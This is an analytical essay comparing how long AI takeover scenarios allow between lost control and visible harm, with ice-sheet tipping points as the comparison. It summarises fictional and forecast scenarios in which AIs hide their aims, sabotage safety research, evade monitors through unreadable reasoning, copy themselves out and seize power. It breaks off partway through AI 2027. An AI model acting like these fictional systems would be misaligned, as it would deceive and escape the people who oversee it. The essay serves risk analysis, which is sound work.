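# Fast AI takeover scenarios: how much time separates losing control from visible harm

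## The date control is lost and the date harm appears

An AI takeover is a hypothetical event in which AI systems gain power over the world's future and people lose it. Researchers who take the possibility seriously disagree about how likely it is and how it would happen. They also disagree about how much time would pass between the date people lose the ability to prevent it and the date its harm becomes obvious. On some accounts, the gap is only days or months. By contrast, warming can make the loss of an ice sheet unavoidable centuries before most of the ice melts.

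Whether a gap of a few days is worse than a gap of centuries depends on when people find out that control has been lost, which neither date shows.

### Commitment, realization, lag and detection

*Commitment* is the moment after which the people concerned can no longer prevent an outcome, whether or not anyone knows it. *Realization* is the period when the committed harm visibly occurs. The *lag* is the time from commitment to the first unmistakable harm. *Detection* is the moment when people who could act learn what is coming, with enough confidence to act on it.

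Detection helps with prevention only if it comes early enough before commitment for people to agree on a response and start it. The length of the lag between losing control and visible harm does not affect this, as two cases with invented dates show.

| Invented case | Detection | Commitment | First unmistakable harm | Time to act | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow harm, late detection | 2060 | 2040 | 2140 | none | 100 years |
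| Fast harm, early detection | January 2038 | January 2040 | February 2040 | 2 years | 1 month |

In the slow case, people spend eighty years watching a harm approach that they can no longer stop. In the fast case, they have two years to stop it, but if they fail, it arrives within weeks. If people would accept only the harm itself as evidence, they would detect the problem too late to prevent it, whether the harm came a day or a century after commitment. A long lag would still give them time to prepare for the harm, move out of its way, or invent a remedy that didn't exist at commitment.

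"Loss of control", the phrase most common in policy documents, can mean commitment or something much milder. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025), written for the evaluation group Apollo Research, reviews existing definitions and finds no agreement, even on whether lost control can be regained. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) quotes the two most official definitions. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI refers to humans "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". The International AI Safety Report adds the condition that there be "no clear path to regaining control". Only the second definition comes close to commitment. A company that lost control of a model for a weekend and then shut it down would meet the European definition, but it would also have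 received a *warning shot*, a limited and visible failure that alerts people while they can still act. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) treats such recoverable losses as the normal case and argues that the term means little unless one specifies whose control is meant and at what level.

Stix and colleagues also describe a "state of vulnerability", in which AI systems have, or could get, enough access, permissions and capability to cause a loss of control, and only a trigger is missing. A society in that state has not yet passed the point of commitment, but it might notice nothing unusual on the day it does.

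Outsiders cannot count on seeing a loss of control either. In *Signals in the Noise*, Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 practitioners about detecting loss of control from publicly available information. They judged the attempt worthwhile but concluded that such methods cannot, on their own, detect a loss of control in real time or with high confidence, because many of the most informative traces are in companies' internal logs. They also report that as AI agents prove useful, operators check less, lose track of what the agents have done, and hand over decisions without meaning to. The evidence is then in the operators' behaviour, and monitoring only the AI will miss it.

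### Kokotajlo's point of no return

Writers on AI usually call commitment the *point of no return*. The standard statement of the idea is *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over* (2020), a short essay by Daniel Kokotajlo, who later led the writing of the scenario AI 2027. People who want to reduce the risk ask when a takeover might happen so they can choose careers that will let them help in time. Kokotajlo argues that they will plan around the wrong date if they picture the takeover as the day AIs command armies and give orders. He says they should plan around the day they lose the ability to reduce the risk significantly, which might come years earlier.

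Kokotajlo offers three examples, and they differ a good deal in what an observer would have seen.

In one of Kokotajlo's scenarios, an artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities, surpasses people but is still confined to its developer's computers. Nobody knows how to align it, meaning how to make it reliably pursue what its makers intend. Other developers will soon build and release their own, and there is no time to persuade them of the danger. The AI has harmed no one and might need years to take over, but Kokotajlo considers it already too late to prevent a takeover.

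In another scenario, many weak and narrow AIs have spread openly through the economy, capabilities are improving much faster than safety techniques, and so much money is at stake that political opposition blocks any slowdown. People may recognize the problem, but they have lost the power to act on it, and they wish they had built a political movement when that opposition was weaker.

In the remaining example, AI is good at persuasion and little else. Either persuasion tools have made public argument so tribal that no government or AI project will take the risk from AI seriously, or the people worried about that risk have become worse at finding the truth. The ability to detect the danger fails before any AI can take over anything.

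The examples are sketches, and Kokotajlo gives no probabilities for them, but they show that commitment can happen without any newsworthy event at the time. Kokotajlo also uses a looser threshold than the strict definition of commitment, placing the date when people have "significantly less influence" than before, even if they still have some. A looser threshold gives an earlier date and a longer lag, which matters when comparing different authors' estimates.

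In support, Kokotajlo quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, who made the same point about existential risk in general in a podcast interview, *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures* by Wiblin, Koehler and Harris (2020). Ord was explaining an estimate of one in six for the chance that humanity fails to get through the century with its potential intact. The estimate covers extinction and irrevocable collapse, and Ord added climate change as a case in which humanity could pass the point of no return long before the effects arrive. The date to watch, Ord said, is "the time when you can do something about it". Ord goes further than Kokotajlo and dates the catastrophe itself to the loss of potential, whenever the deaths occur. This follows from Ord's definition of an existential catastrophe in another interview from that spring, the Future of Life Institute's *The Precipice* (2020),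 as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, a collapse in the set of futures that people could still bring about.

### No return relative to what?

Ord's clearest illustration in the podcast was an asteroid. The critical time is the last date for launching a mission to deflect it, or for starting to stockpile enough food. Those two dates could be years apart. An asteroid ten times as wide has a thousand times the mass, and Ord also mentions that no known method would deflect one big enough to threaten extinction. In that case there is no deflection date, but there is still a last date for starting to stockpile food.

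A critic illustrated this difficulty in the comments on Kokotajlo's essay with the example of a falling one-kilogram ball. We can't say when it becomes too late to stop the ball from hitting the ground until we know what is available to stop it. Suppose it is a net that can hold the ball only if the ball's momentum is below *X* kilogram-metres per second. A ball dropped from rest gains 9.8 kilogram-metres per second of momentum every second, so the point of no return comes *X*/9.8 seconds after release.

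A ball takes three seconds to fall 44 metres. If the net can hold 9.8 units, commitment comes after one second and the lag is two seconds. If the net is twice as strong, commitment comes after two seconds and the lag is one second, but the ball hits the ground at the same moment. The lag therefore depends partly on the interventions people have, and a short lag can be good news because it may mean that people could have stopped the process until very late. A takeover with a lag of one week, in a world where the off switch works until that week, is a better prospect than the same takeover in a world that lost the off switch ten years earlier.

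The critic also objected that the point of no return depends on which counterfactuals one allows, whereas an AI's seizure of power would be a physical event that a historian could date. The critic expected influence to drain away gradually, with some of it already gone in 1960, when the mathematician Norbert Wiener did not drop everything to work on alignment. Kokotajlo answered that the essay had tied the date to a particular "we" and that the loss is measured from the influence this group has today, so chances missed in 1960 do not count. The essay had also conceded that influence might fade over several years, and that the fading might already have begun. The critic thought the essay treated this as an afterthought when it should have been the main picture.

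The critic is right about the concept. I think most readers would agree, and Kokotajlo did not really dispute it. The practical advice still holds, because a person choosing a career is considering a fairly definite set of actions.

Climate scientists have shown that a point of no return can be dated precisely if the date is relative to stated assumptions. Aengenheyster, Feng and colleagues, in *The point of no return for climate action* (2018), calculated the latest year in which governments could start cutting emissions and still have a 67 per cent chance of keeping warming below 2 °C in 2100. If the share of renewable energy then rises by 2 per cent a year, that year is 2035. If it rises by 5 per cent a year, it is 2045. Allowing only a 5 per cent risk of missing the target brings the date forward to 2022, while removing large amounts of carbon dioxide late in the century delays it from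 2035 to 2042. These dates can all be correct because each depends on a stated target, policy and tolerance for risk. An equivalent date for AI takeover would need a model linking policies to the probability of takeover, which is far harder to build than a model linking emissions to temperature. Even in climate science, some researchers object to the language of thresholds. Kopp, Gilmore and colleagues (2025), in *'Tipping points' confuse and can distract from urgent climate action*, argue that talk of tipping points oversimplifies complex systems and conveys urgency without giving people a useful basis for action.

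The computer scientist Stuart Russell has proposed an even earlier date. In *AI Has Already Entered The 'Loss Of Control' Transition*, Gardels reports Russell's view that another transition, much harder to perceive, comes before the "loss-of-control transition", after which people have no say in what happens. This earlier transition occurs when the time left before the loss of control becomes shorter than the time needed to solve the control problem. If the loss of control is eight years away and a solution is ten years away, the earlier transition has already occurred, though nothing has visibly changed. Russell says that most of the people he talks to believe we have passed this point.

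That is a report of opinion among Russell's acquaintances, and both figures are guesses. The idea fits the ball and the net quite well. Russell's earlier transition is a point of no return relative to one intervention, solving the control problem, if that work and AI development both continue at their present pace. If governments slowed development or researchers worked faster, the time available (eight years) could again exceed the time needed (ten). The transition is commitment in the strict sense only if neither can happen.

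### How fast AI improves and how long the lag lasts

Much of the debate about timing uses the vocabulary of Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). A *superintelligence* is an AI much better than the best humans at virtually every cognitive task. *Takeoff* is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. *Superintelligence 6*, a chapter summary for an online reading group, gives Bostrom's three speeds: a slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. Later authors have used different start and end points. A report from the funder Open Philanthropy concentrates on the period before Bostrom's, from AI that is below human level but already has a huge impact to AI that can do all cognitive work. Two people who predict a "fast takeoff" may therefore have different periods in mind.

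Bostrom also uses the term *decisive strategic advantage*, which Katja Grace (2014), in *Superintelligence 7*, summarises as "a level of technological and other advantages sufficient for complete world domination". A faster takeoff makes such an advantage more likely, because a project a few months ahead can extend its lead much further in that time. The situation is *unipolar* if one system or developer dominates and *multipolar* if several have comparable power. Grace adds that AI could outperform the whole of humanity without giving anyone a decisive advantage, if different parties control its many copies.

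If an AI had hostile aims and a decisive strategic advantage, people would already be past commitment. Kokotajlo's examples suggest that commitment can also come well before any AI has such an advantage, so the two need separate dates. Common usage treats them as one event. The community wiki entry *AI Takeoff* defines takeoff as the process by which an AI becomes superintelligent "and capable enough to control the fate of civilization", as if forecasting one meant forecasting the other.

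Kokotajlo argues in *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds* (2020) that advances in AI would speed up economic growth after some delay and might cause a point of no return after some other delay, with no particular reason for the delays to match. Automating a large part of the economy requires AI cheaper than human workers, along with new products and factories. Gaining influence over a government might take only one system, even if it costs a million dollars a day to run. As a historical parallel, Kokotajlo notes that European powers ruled most of the Americas and dominated the oceans by 1700, but world economic growth didn't speed up much until around 1850. The parallel supports the claim that control can be lost before growth speeds up. It is weaker evidence of a lag between losing control and visible harm, because the people whom Europeans conquered had seen unmistakable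 harm long before 1700.

The essay's two contrasting scenarios are more useful. In one, weaker AI systems earn large profits for years, several developers compete, and smaller failures alarm the public. Then somebody creates an AGI that conceals its aims. It needs only to neutralise its opposition, so the point of no return follows soon afterwards, and research accelerates so much that world growth jumps from 3 per cent a year to 300. The lag in this scenario is short, even though it follows a slow approach with many warnings.

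In the other scenario, a government and a technology company pool the country's main computing centres and scale up existing designs until they have a human-level AGI that costs $10,000 per hour of thinking. The AGI is clever enough to help convince officials that its safeguards are sufficient, and the point of no return soon passes. Its cost, the shortage of computing power and the remaining restrictions then hold it back for years. World output doubles over a four-year period before it first doubles in a single year, so this counts as a slow takeoff by a widely used economic definition, even though people lose control near the start.

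## Why ice-sheet loss is slow, and what that slowness does and does not reveal

The loss of an ice sheet is among the slowest disasters that people could cause. In *Warming of +1.5 °C is too high for polar ice sheets*, Stokes, Bamber and colleagues (2025) estimate that Greenland holds enough ice to raise sea level by 7.4 metres, and West Antarctica enough to raise it by 5.3 metres. Most of that rise would come centuries or millennia after the warming that caused it. This lag makes ice sheets a natural comparison for anyone who hopes that a loss of control over AI would be slow enough to notice and correct.

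### How an ice sheet becomes committed to loss

An ice sheet keeps its size as long as snowfall replaces the ice that melts or breaks off into the sea. When warming increases melting, the sheet can keep shrinking rather than settle at a smaller size, because losing ice causes further loss. The mechanism differs between Greenland and West Antarctica.

In Greenland, the feedback occurs because melting lowers the surface of the ice into warmer air, which melts it faster. Beyond a certain amount of warming, snowfall can no longer replace the lost ice, and the ice sheet keeps shrinking even if the climate warms no further. Stokes and colleagues attribute the collapse of part of the North American ice sheet at the end of the last ice age to the same feedback. That collapse raised sea level by almost four metres a century.

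Much of West Antarctica's ice rests on rock below sea level, and in many places the rock gets deeper inland. The ice flows outward until it reaches the grounding line, where it lifts off the rock and floats. Loss begins when warm ocean water thins the floating ice, which had been holding back the ice behind it. The grounding line then retreats onto deeper rock, where the ice is thicker and more of it flows into the sea, so the line retreats again. Glaciologists call this marine ice sheet instability. The retreat can slow where the rock slopes upward. Some researchers propose a faster mechanism, in which tall ice cliffs collapse one after another, but others dispute it, and there is no evidence that it is happening now.

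Neither process reverses easily. According to Stokes and colleagues, ice sheets retreat over centuries to millennia but take tens of thousands of years to regrow, and West Antarctica would not regain its present extent unless the climate cooled to 1 °C below its pre-industrial level.

### Thresholds and timescales

Most current estimates of climate tipping points start from *Exceeding 1.5°C global warming could trigger multiple climate tipping points* (Armstrong McKay, Staal and colleagues, 2022), a synthesis of more than 200 papers. It defines a climate tipping point as the amount of warming beyond which change in part of the climate system sustains itself. *The implications of overshooting 1.5 °C on Earth system tipping elements* (Ritchie, Steinert and colleagues, 2026) combined these estimates with updates from 2023. The table gives a selection, with warming measured from pre-industrial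 levels.

| Part of the climate system | Threshold in °C (range) | Years for the change to play out (range) |
|---|---|---|
| Greenland ice sheet | 1.5 (0.8–3.0) | 10,000 (1,000–15,000) |
| West Antarctic ice sheet | 1.5 (1.0–3.0) | 2,000 (500–13,000) |
| Marine basins of East Antarctica | 3.0 (2.0–6.0) | 2,000 (500–10,000) |
| Atlantic overturning circulation | 4.0 (1.4–8.0) | 50 (15–300) |
| Amazon rainforest | 3.5 (2.0–6.0) | 100 (50–200) |
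| Warm-water coral reefs | 1.2 (1.0–1.5) | 10 |

The planet has warmed by about 1.3 °C, and current policies would take it to about 2.6 °C later this century. Given the range for Greenland's threshold, we may have already crossed it, or we may not cross it before 2100.

Later work has not settled the threshold. In *Overshooting the critical threshold for the Greenland ice sheet*, Bochow, Poltronieri and colleagues (2023) ran two independent ice-sheet models and found a threshold between 1.7 and 2.3 °C. Stokes and colleagues note that best estimates have tended to fall as knowledge improved: Greenland's went from 3.1 °C to 1.6 and then 1.5, and East Antarctica's from 17–20 °C to 2–3 °C for its marine sectors. They suggest, explicitly as a hypothesis, that a safe limit lies near 1 °C. This limit is somewhat different from the thresholds above because it describes how cool the climate must be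 to keep the ice sheets broadly in balance.

Winkelmann, Garbe and colleagues (2026) give the most detailed recent estimates for Antarctica in *Mapping tipping risks from Antarctic ice basins under global warming*. They raised the temperature in an ice-sheet model more slowly than the ice could respond, paused at each whole degree until the ice stopped changing, and examined 18 drainage basins separately. Some basins shrank gradually as the model warmed, while others barely changed over several degrees and then lost most of their ice within one more. The basin that feeds the Thwaites and Pine Island glaciers lost about 70 per cent of its ice at 1 °C of warming, enough to raise sea level by 0.9 metres. Between 1 and 2 °C, West Antarctica was committed to eventually losing about 40 per cent of its ice, equivalent to 2.1 metres of sea-level rise.

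"Committed" losses here are those that would follow if people never brought the temperature back down. The model holds each temperature for as long as the ice takes to adjust, which can be thousands of years.

### Crossing a threshold and coming back

Winkelmann says in *New study identifies sequence of critical thresholds for Antarctic ice basins* (2026), a statement from the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, that "Crossing a tipping point doesn't mean immediate collapse". The mathematics of *overshoot*, a temporary crossing that people reverse before the system tips, supports the stronger claim that crossing need not lead to collapse at all.

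*Inverse-square law between time and amplitude for crossing tipping thresholds* (Ritchie, Karabacak and Sieber, 2017) shows how far and for how long a system can exceed its threshold and still recover. Just beyond the threshold, the forces on the system almost cancel, so it drifts away from its old state slowly, and it moves faster the further beyond the threshold it is. They found that the system recovers only if the size of the overshoot, multiplied by the square of its duration, stays below a limit that depends on the system. An overshoot four times as large can therefore last only half as long.

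Ritchie, Clarke and colleagues (2021), in *Overshooting tipping point thresholds in a changing climate*, put the rule in a form that is easier to use. The system does not tip if

χ < 16τ²/*t*², or equivalently *t* < 4τ/√χ.

Here *t* is the time spent above the threshold. The size of the overshoot, χ, is how far the peak rises above the threshold divided by how far below the threshold warming finally settles. The system's timescale, τ, is how long the system takes to recover from a small disturbance at that final level. Because τ isn't the time a collapse takes, the years in the table above can't be used as its value.

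Suppose two systems share a threshold of 2 °C, and warming peaks at 2.5 °C before settling at 1.5 °C. The peak is half a degree above the threshold and the final level half a degree below it, so χ = 1 and the permitted time above the threshold is 4τ. That is up to 40 years for a system that recovers in 10 years and 400 for one that recovers in 100. With a peak of 4 °C, χ rises to 4 and the limits fall to 20 and 200 years, but the slower system's limit is still ten times as long because the limit is proportional to τ.

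A small overshoot of a climate threshold can be more dangerous than a larger one if it lasts longer. Ritchie and colleagues (2021) simulated the Atlantic overturning circulation, the currents that carry warm water north, with an assumed threshold of 4 °C. In one run, warming exceeded the threshold by 1 °C and took about 3,500 years to settle at 1.5 °C, and the circulation collapsed. In the other, warming exceeded the threshold by 2 °C but settled within 1,150 years, and the circulation recovered. (Their model responds over centuries, more slowly than the central estimate in the table.) They found that the Amazon and the Indian monsoon could withstand an overshoot for only decades, or even years.

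An ice sheet melts slowly, so its loss becomes irrevocable some time after it crosses its tipping point, on the date when people can no longer cool the planet quickly enough to save it. Like the point of no return in AI, that date depends on what people are able to do. The 2026 review by Ritchie and colleagues reports that a return to 1.5 °C by 2100 looks feasible only if warming peaks at about 1.8 °C or less, because removing carbon dioxide from the air is slow and hard to scale up. Manjana Milkoreit, in the Global Challenges Foundation's *Governing the unthinkable*, calls tipping processes "moments of commitment to irrevocable systemic shifts". That is nearly right for a coral reef, because nobody can reverse global warming in the few years available to save one, but it places the commitment too early for an ice sheet.

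A slow system's grace period is no longer than a fast system's when each is measured against the system's own recovery time. Ice sheets leave people time to respond only because people can act quickly compared with the ice.

It is uncertain how far and for how long warming can exceed an ice sheet's threshold without committing the ice to loss. In the 2021 study's simple model, an ice cap with a threshold of 2 °C survived a peak of 3 °C if warming settled at 1.5 °C within 400 years. Ritchie, Huntingford and Cox, in *Climate tipping is not instantaneous*, used another simple model, in which Greenland did not tip until the overshoot had lasted more than 10,000 years. Bochow and colleagues' more realistic models gave results somewhere between these two. Greenland's ice largely survived peaks of 6 °C or more, provided that warming dropped below 1.5 °C within a few centuries. Even then, the sea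 could rise temporarily by up to several metres, which could flood a great many cities.

The rule is also limited because it assumes a system that starts in balance and has a particular kind of threshold. The 2026 review describes systems that tip because conditions change too quickly, sometimes before they reach any threshold. In one simple model of the Atlantic circulation, some fast overshoots were more dangerous than slower ones. Ice sheets also interact with oceans and forests, and most of the known interactions make tipping more likely.

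### What people can see

Satellites have measured the ice sheets systematically since 1992. Stokes and colleagues report that the combined loss from Greenland and Antarctica rose from 105 billion tonnes a year in 1992–1996 to 372 billion in 2016–2020. This is a clear record of how much ice the sheets are losing, but a person deciding what to do also needs to know whether the loss would stop if the warming did.

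Experts disagree about whether the part of West Antarctica that contains the Thwaites and Pine Island glaciers has already passed a tipping point. In the literature that Stokes and colleagues review, some researchers think unstable retreat has already begun. A recent stability analysis found that the present retreat is still reversible, but would eventually become irreversible if today's climate persisted. In other simulations, some catchments kept losing ice even with melting reduced to zero, which suggests that a tipping point may already have passed.

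The retreat of these two glaciers may have started with a long El Niño episode in the 1940s. In 1990 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change still considered it impossible to judge whether Antarctica was gaining or losing ice. If the dating is right, the retreat continued for about half a century before anyone could establish even the direction of change. Temperature is easier to measure, but the panel defines warming by a 20-year average, so it would confirm that the world had passed 1.5 °C about a decade after it happened.

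Researchers can sometimes detect a threshold statistically before a system reaches it. As the system gets closer, the forces that restore it weaken, and it recovers more slowly from small disturbances. Each measurement then resembles the previous one more closely (higher *autocorrelation*), and the fluctuations grow. Ritchie, Karabacak and Sieber give an approximate formula for the rate of recovery, (1 − *a*)/Δ*t*, where *a* is the autocorrelation between measurements taken Δ*t* apart. If yearly measurements have an autocorrelation of 0.5, the system recovers in about two years; at 0.9, recovery takes about ten. In 2021, Niklas Boers and Martin Rypdal found such a slowing in western Greenland and took it to suggest that the ice there was close to a tipping point.

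These methods are least reliable in the situations that matter most for the comparison with AI. The 2026 review warns that they can fail for systems that are out of balance, as ice sheets usually are, because they respond over millennia to a climate that changes over decades. Predicting a tipping date from the signal also requires an assumption about future warming. The signal shows only that a system is approaching its threshold. The review finds no comparable technique for showing that a system has crossed its threshold but not yet tipped, when people would most want to know how long they had left to reverse course.

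Kopp and colleagues argue that even the standard examples of tipping points fit the concept badly. Ice-sheet loss is self-amplifying and irreversible, but it is not abrupt on human timescales. There may also be no single threshold. In some climate models, the Atlantic circulation collapses in one run and survives in another with identical greenhouse gases. Winkelmann and colleagues' results partly support this, since Antarctica has many thresholds and some of its basins have no sharp one. The feedbacks are still real, and ice loss can be irreversible even when the threshold is gradual.

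A political objection matters more for the question of warning. Kopp and colleagues argue that governments tend to act after a visible crisis, and that tipping is too abstract and too hard to recognise to serve as one. They expect policy on melting ice sheets to follow extreme coastal floods. But those floods happen as the effects of ice loss arrive, which may be long after the loss became unavoidable.

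### What the comparison with AI would need

Anyone who argues that losing control of AI would be like losing an ice sheet has to show that AI shares three features with the ice: the loss unfolds slowly, there is a known variable to measure, and there is time to reverse the loss. A system can have some of these features without the others. Coral reefs have a well-measured variable, ocean temperature, but they die quickly and leave almost no time to reverse the loss. The loss of Thwaites Glacier may turn out to be slow and well measured but already too late to reverse.

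When harm unfolds slowly, most of it is still ahead when the first of it appears. On its own, this gives people time to adapt. Harm also unfolds slowly in Kokotajlo's scenario, where an expensive AI wins over officials early and then needs years to expand, but people have already lost control during those years.

The variable has to track how close commitment is, and people have to know roughly which values are dangerous. Temperature meets both conditions for ice sheets, though the dangerous value is uncertain by a degree or more either way. There are many measurements of AI, but test scores show what a system can do and are little help in judging whether people could still stop it. An AI with hostile aims might also behave well while it is being observed, a problem that doesn't arise with ice.

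Crossing a threshold can be reversed only if there is time before the outcome becomes irreversible and a way to go back that works within that time. For an ice sheet, the way back is to cool the planet, and the ice does nothing to prevent it. For AI, it would be something like shutting systems down or withdrawing their access, and this would have to keep working after the systems had become capable enough to resist.

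## How much time the published takeover scenarios allow

No AI takeover has ever happened, so most ideas about the timing of one come from scenarios, which are invented accounts of how AI systems might gain control. Some include dates and forecasts. In the scenarios that give dates, the lag between losing control and visible harm ranges from about four days to two and a half years.

### Bostrom's phases and Yudkowsky's strike

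Two of the most influential accounts leave the lag open. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* has an outline in four phases, which *Superintelligence 8* (2014), from the same online reading group as the earlier chapter summaries, sets out as follows:

1. *Pre-criticality*: researchers build a "seed" AI that becomes more and more useful for improving itself.
2. *Recursive self-improvement*: the AI becomes the main force behind its own improvement and perhaps acquires any important abilities it still lacks.
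3. *Covert preparation*: it makes a long-term plan, pretends to be friendly, and escapes human control if it needs to.
4. *Overt implementation*: it carries out the plan openly, perhaps starting by killing people to remove opposition.

Harm becomes unmistakable when the fourth phase begins. People lose control before then, probably during the third phase, covert preparation. The lag can't be longer than that phase unless they lose control before it starts. The outline doesn't say how long covert preparation lasts. SuperSummary, a publisher of study guides, reports that Bostrom thought the second phase, the takeoff, was more likely to be fast or moderate than slow. But an AI that became superintelligent in an afternoon could still spend ten years preparing.

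The outline also depends on the assumption that intelligence brings power. Bostrom lists six "superpowers" that would help an AI take control, including strategy, hacking, social manipulation and technology research. He counts an ability as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds that of the rest of civilization combined. The computer scientist Ernest Davis objected that a large gain in intelligence does not necessarily bring a large gain in power. Bostrom had compared the gap between a superintelligence and a person to the gap between a person and a mouse, and Davis asked what would follow if it were more like the gap between an elephant and a mouse. If Davis is right, people could still be able to stop an AI long after it finished improving itself, so commitment would come later and the lag before visible harm would be shorter.

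Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), describes a fourth phase that takes almost no time. In a passage from *AGI Ruin* (2022) that AI Impacts quotes, he wrote that losing a conflict with a powerful AI would look at least as deadly as if everybody on Earth "suddenly falls over dead within the same second". That describes only how long the harm takes once it starts. Elsewhere he has described an AI that hides every hostile act while it raises its chance of success from 90 per cent to 99 and then to 99.9999, and strikes when further delay would gain it almost nothing. People's chance of stopping it could fall from one in ten to one in a million over a week or many years, without any visible event.

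AI Impacts objects that an AI which killed everyone in a society like today's would probably doom itself too. People run the power stations and chip factories, so a sudden strike makes sense only for an AI that no longer needs them. In reply to this kind of objection, MIRI's *What’s an example of how ASI takeover could occur?* argues that a superintelligence would need people only briefly. By then people would have handed much of their infrastructure to AI, and a superintelligence could pay or trick them into building the rest. MIRI adds that algae are in effect solar-powered factories that can double in number in less than a day. Algae are good evidence that physics allows such factories, but weak evidence about how long an AI would take to design one and get it working, which would determine the lag between losing control and visible harm.

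### A lag of days: Gwern's short story

The fastest scenario with a timeline is a work of fiction, *It Looks Like You're Trying To Take Over The World* (2022), by the pseudonymous writer Gwern. Its headings run from "1 Second" to "1 Century". In the story, a researcher starts a routine training run and goes out for the evening. The AI has learned to get reward on many kinds of tasks, and overnight it works out that it could get far more by seizing the computers that issue the reward. Before the researcher wakes up, the AI has copied itself to a machine outside the company.

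Over the next week, people detect the AI but fail to stop it. On Saturday, cryptocurrency traders notice some impossibly large sales, which the AI has made to raise money. By Sunday it has spread to about a billion devices. On Monday a government AI, carefully built to remain under human supervision, concludes that officials should shut everything down. The staff on duty have no authority to do that, so they rerun the analysis to rule out a false alarm, and the rogue AI destroys the facility before they finish. On Wednesday a few investigators realise what is happening. On Thursday they take much of the internet offline, which causes an instant global recession and barely slows the AI. At the "1 Month" mark, nuclear missiles launch.

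Commitment probably falls on the Sunday, since nobody could realistically remove every copy from a billion devices. If the recession is the first unmistakable harm, the lag is four days, and mass death follows about three weeks later. Signs appear throughout. A day before commitment, the traders find the flaw that the AI exploited, but they assume it was an ordinary theft. The discovery would have helped only if they had suspected an escaped AI.

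The lag in Gwern's story is short because the AI doesn't know whether anyone has noticed its escape. It would do better to hide and proceed slowly, over years or even decades, if nobody had noticed, but hiding could be fatal if someone had, because only one copy of it exists. So it hurries. With the same abilities and the same careless researcher, the lag could have been a thousand times as long if the AI had known it was undetected.

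A commenter on *It Looks Like You’re Trying To Take Over The Narrative*, a response to the story, pointed out another assumption: one engineer can train this AI, yet the world does not already contain many specialised models of similar size, some of them presumably good at finding and fixing security flaws. The commenter thought this somewhat implausible unless regulation had prevented people from training them. The story does include such a regulation, a reporting threshold for large training runs, but the plot depends heavily on it.

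### A lag of months: Sable and U3

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, describes a slower takeover. According to SuperSummary's study guide, an AI called Sable spends one night on mathematics problems at its developer, Galvanic. It reasons in strings of numbers that the company's monitors cannot follow, and it arranges its thinking so that the next round of training will reinforce its plans. Days later, Galvanic releases it to corporate customers. Sable steals a copy of itself, runs that copy unmonitored, and replaces a smaller public model with one of its own design. For about five months it gathers money, helpers and laboratory access and begins to sabotage rival AI projects, and then it causes an engineered epidemic.

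The point after which people can no longer prevent the takeover is harder to date in the Sable story than in Gwern's. If it comes once Sable is running unmonitored, the epidemic follows about half a year later. But at that stage Sable cannot safely improve itself, depends on people to keep its computers running, and cannot reach some military AI projects. Its main worry is that one of those projects will produce a competitor. So people might still have been able to prevent the takeover until the epidemic, which kills a tenth of the population in six months and ends resistance to automation. In that case, there is almost no lag between losing control and visible harm.

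People can see the harm the epidemic does, but nobody recognises it as an attack by an AI, and the police arrest a researcher. Governments then devote every available AI chip to running Sable's smaller model, because it designs treatments, and factories build robots to replace the dead. Over two years of visible catastrophe, people grow more dependent on the AI that caused it.

The sequence is also unusual because the mass deaths come before superintelligence, so a forecaster who treated superintelligence as the start of the danger would be more than two years late. Sable does not understand its own workings well enough to improve itself until three years after it leaves the laboratory. It then needs about a week to develop the molecular machinery that makes the remaining people unnecessary.

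*How AI Takeover Might Happen in 2 Years* (Clymer, 2025) begins in early 2025 with the first capable computer-using AIs and reaches the collapse of society about two years later. An AI called U3 automates research at its developer while appearing cooperative. Once superintelligent, it secretly takes over the company's infrastructure, sabotages safety measures, and spreads copies of itself, including to rival countries. It uses false intelligence to start a conventional war between major powers, then releases biological weapons. With the help of human collaborators and industrial bases it prepared in secret, it outgrows what remains of the world's governments and eventually confines the few surviving humans.

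Humans have lost control of U3 by the time its copies have spread and the safety measures no longer work. The first unmistakable harm is the war, though it would look like a war between people. The lag between the two must be well under two years, because the scenario's two years also include developing the AI. U3 shortens the lag by acting before there is a full robot economy, weakening governments until a small hidden industry is enough to beat them. This answer to AI Impacts' objection differs from MIRI's.

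*Blueprint for AI Armageddon*, a Cognitive Revolution podcast episode that includes a reading of the story, describes it as fictional yet plausible. The two years are nearly over, and these events have not happened. That is evidence against the story's start date, but weak evidence about the order of events or the time between losing control and visible harm.

### Two and a half years: the race ending of AI 2027

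The most detailed scenario is the AI Futures Project's *AI 2027* (2025), by Kokotajlo and four co-authors. It follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, and its Chinese rival, and has two endings. In the "race" ending, OpenBrain keeps going despite signs that its AI is working against it.

In AI 2027, OpenBrain has an AI that can do the work of its best programmers in March 2027, one that surpasses its best researchers in August or September, and superintelligence in December, nine months after the first milestone. AI 2027 says the year's progress might plausibly happen up to five times faster or slower, which means it could take anywhere from ten weeks to five years.

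In September, researchers find that an AI called Agent-4 does better at some safety research when they add noise to its workings, as if it had been using some of its ability to sabotage the work. Probes of its internal activity also show it thinking about deception and takeover when it has no reason to. The safety team wants to stop using it. In October someone leaks their memo to the *New York Times*, Congress issues subpoenas, and foreign leaders demand a pause. But the evidence is circumstantial and the Chinese project is two months behind, so a committee of company and government representatives votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4. Agent-4 then designs a successor, Agent-5, that is loyal to Agent-4.

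By December, senior officials and military leaders are consulting Agent-5 for hours every day. The scenario calls this "probably the last month in which humans had any plausible chance" of controlling their future. Agent-5 might be able to seize power by force at this point, but people could probably still unplug it if they tried. The off switch therefore works on the day humans lose control, or until very shortly before, but by then there is no prospect that anyone in authority will want to use it.

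The next two and a half years contain a great deal of visible change and very little that looks like harm:

- **2028.** OpenBrain releases Agent-5 to the public. People lose jobs, but the government manages the change well and pays them generously. The United States and China, each on the advice of its own AI, open special economic zones where AI directs construction. By December the zones are making a million robots a month.
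- **2029.** Both countries have built terrifying weapons. They agree to replace their AIs with a jointly designed successor, which is supposed to serve everyone and actually serves the two AIs. Most diseases have cures and poverty has ended.
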